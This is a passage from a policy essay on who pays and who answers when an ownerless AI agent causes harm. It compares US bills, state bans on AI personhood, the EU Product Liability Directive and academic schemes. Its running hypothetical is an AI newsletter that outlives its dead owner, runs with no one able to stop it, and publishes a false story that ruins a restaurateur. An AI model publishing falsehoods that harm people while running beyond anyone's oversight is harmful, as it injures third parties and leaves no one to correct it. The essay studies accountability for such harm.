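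Even if it does, it will not help the restaurateur, because publishing a false story is not hacking. The duty on developers is still the most relevant part for ownerless systems. It applies before anyone launches the agent, so it doesn't depend on whether the operator is alive or traceable.

Two other bills assume that someone is using the system. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says he introduced it in July as S. 5051. Under the draft, as summarized by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), each agent would owe a duty of loyalty to its user, so an agent with no user would owe that duty to no one. The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for harm from their systems. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee,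 it would also make deployers liable if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it, but the newsletter's owner did neither.

Several US states have passed or proposed laws against treating AI systems as legal persons. Idaho passed one in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists further bills or laws in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* describes an Ohio bill that would go further by forbidding AI systems to own property, manage bank accounts or serve as company executives, and by making human owners or developers responsible for any harm.

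Bans like these would affect the proposals above in different ways. A ban on personhood alone would still let a court seize an AI system's money, if Alexander and colleagues are right that this doesn't require the system to be a person. It might also allow A-corps, since the legal person would be the company and not the AI systems running it. Ohio's bill would apparently rule out A-corps, because it would bar AI systems from managing them.

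The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 addresses cases where a victim has nobody to sue. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems. A manufacturer has to pay for the harm that a defect causes, even if it was not careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim compensation from others in the supply chain, such as the importer. A shop that cannot name its supplier or one of these firms within a month of a victim's request may become liable itself.

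The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity, so the volunteer who fixed the email software is not liable under it. But a company that builds free code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. This puts the cost on whoever makes money from the code, and leaves nobody to pay for damage caused by a system that a hobbyist assembles from free parts and gives away.

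The directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up schemes that compensate victims when no one is liable or when the liable firm is insolvent or no longer exists. These schemes should preferably not use public money. A claim normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market, so a system that runs for decades could outlast the right to sue over it.

None of this would help the restaurateur, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and she has lost her business and her reputation.

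### The newsletter under each scheme

Suppose that each scheme had been in force when the owner launched his newsletter, and that he had complied with it.

| | Who pays the restaurateur | Who can stop the program | Who answers to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability of the makers (Vladeck) | The model's developer, if a court counts it as a maker | No one new | The developer, about the model only |
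| Insured machine (Vladeck) | The insurer, if the policy is still in force | The kill switch, once the policy lapses | No one |
| Six layers (Rajagopalan) | The insurer | Whoever has the power to suspend it | The person in the register, who is dead unless someone has replaced him |
| Ship model (Leibo and colleagues) | The newsletter's own account | A court, if it can find every copy | No one |
| A-corp (*How to Count AIs*) | The company's account | The heirs, as its new owners | The heirs, once they know about it |
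| Animal-law scheme (Harvard Magazine) | A compensation fund, if one covers foxes | No one in particular | No one |
| Human-of-record (Truthdig) | The successor, if the law makes her liable and she can afford it | The successor | The successor |

Most of the schemes would get the restaurateur some money, and several would have stopped the program before it sent the story. Only those that keep a living person in a defined role can also give her someone who can explain what happened, and they all need a rule for replacing that person.

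### Whether personhood lets people shift the blame

Cody Maynard, the legislator behind Oklahoma's bill, says AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He worries that the maker of a self-driving car could blame the car for a crash, which Truthdig calls "responsibility laundering". Sharkey objected to making robots legal persons for a similar reason. The moral reply was that one party's blame does not reduce another's, but a legal rule can reduce what someone has to pay.

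Legal personhood for an AI wouldn't by itself shield the people behind it from liability. An estate agent's employee is a legal person, and his firm still has to pay when he lies to a buyer. Limited liability is what protects the people behind a company, because they normally lose only the money they put in. A publisher could put its riskiest program into an A-corp with £500 in the bank and let the A-corp go bankrupt when the first victim sued. The critics are right about a version of the A-corp that allowed this, but the law could prevent it by requiring enough insurance and by holding owners liable for harm they could reasonably have averted, as *How to Count AIs* suggests.

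Firms also try to shift blame when AI systems are not legal persons. Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot, which no law recognised as a person. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A state that bans AI personhood but ignores such contracts does little to keep responsibility with the people who build the systems.

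Treating the program as a legal person does not release a dead owner from anything he could have paid. But if the law accepted the program's money as full settlement whenever nobody came forward, living owners could avoid liability by disappearing. The ship model can prevent this, provided that the search for the owner continues after the injured person takes the program's money. If he were found alive, she could still sue him for the rest.

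### Paying and answering

An insurer that paid the restaurateur £300,000 would be fulfilling its contract. It would not be taking the blame for the story, and neither would a compensation fund or the person who bought a seized server at auction. If everyone involved took reasonable care, these payments do not narrow the responsibility gap. Da Silva thinks it unfair to transfer liability to someone who is not fully responsible, but this objection is weaker when the payer agreed to the risk and charged for it.

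The law can create a moral responsibility by giving someone a duty in advance. Nobody currently has the job of checking whether a stranger's newsletter is still running after its owner's death, so nobody is to blame for failing to check. If the law gave that job to a registrar or a named successor and she ignored it, she would be negligent, and people could blame her as they would blame a lifeguard who left the pool. She would be responsible only for what she did or failed to do after taking the job.

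She would need enough time and power to do it. Companies already hire people to lend their names to boards they know little about, and the same could happen here. A man might accept £50 per agent to be the human-of-record for 4,000 of them, far more than he could supervise. A court could make him pay for every false story they sent. He would deserve blame for taking on duties he knew he could not perform, and so would the owners who hired him for that reason. But he would have no better explanation for the restaurateur than the insurer had.

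A successor responsible for one newsletter could do the job properly. If the owner had named his daughter, and she had agreed, she would not be to blame for a story that went out the night he died. But the next morning she would have the restaurateur's complaint and the password she needed to act on it.
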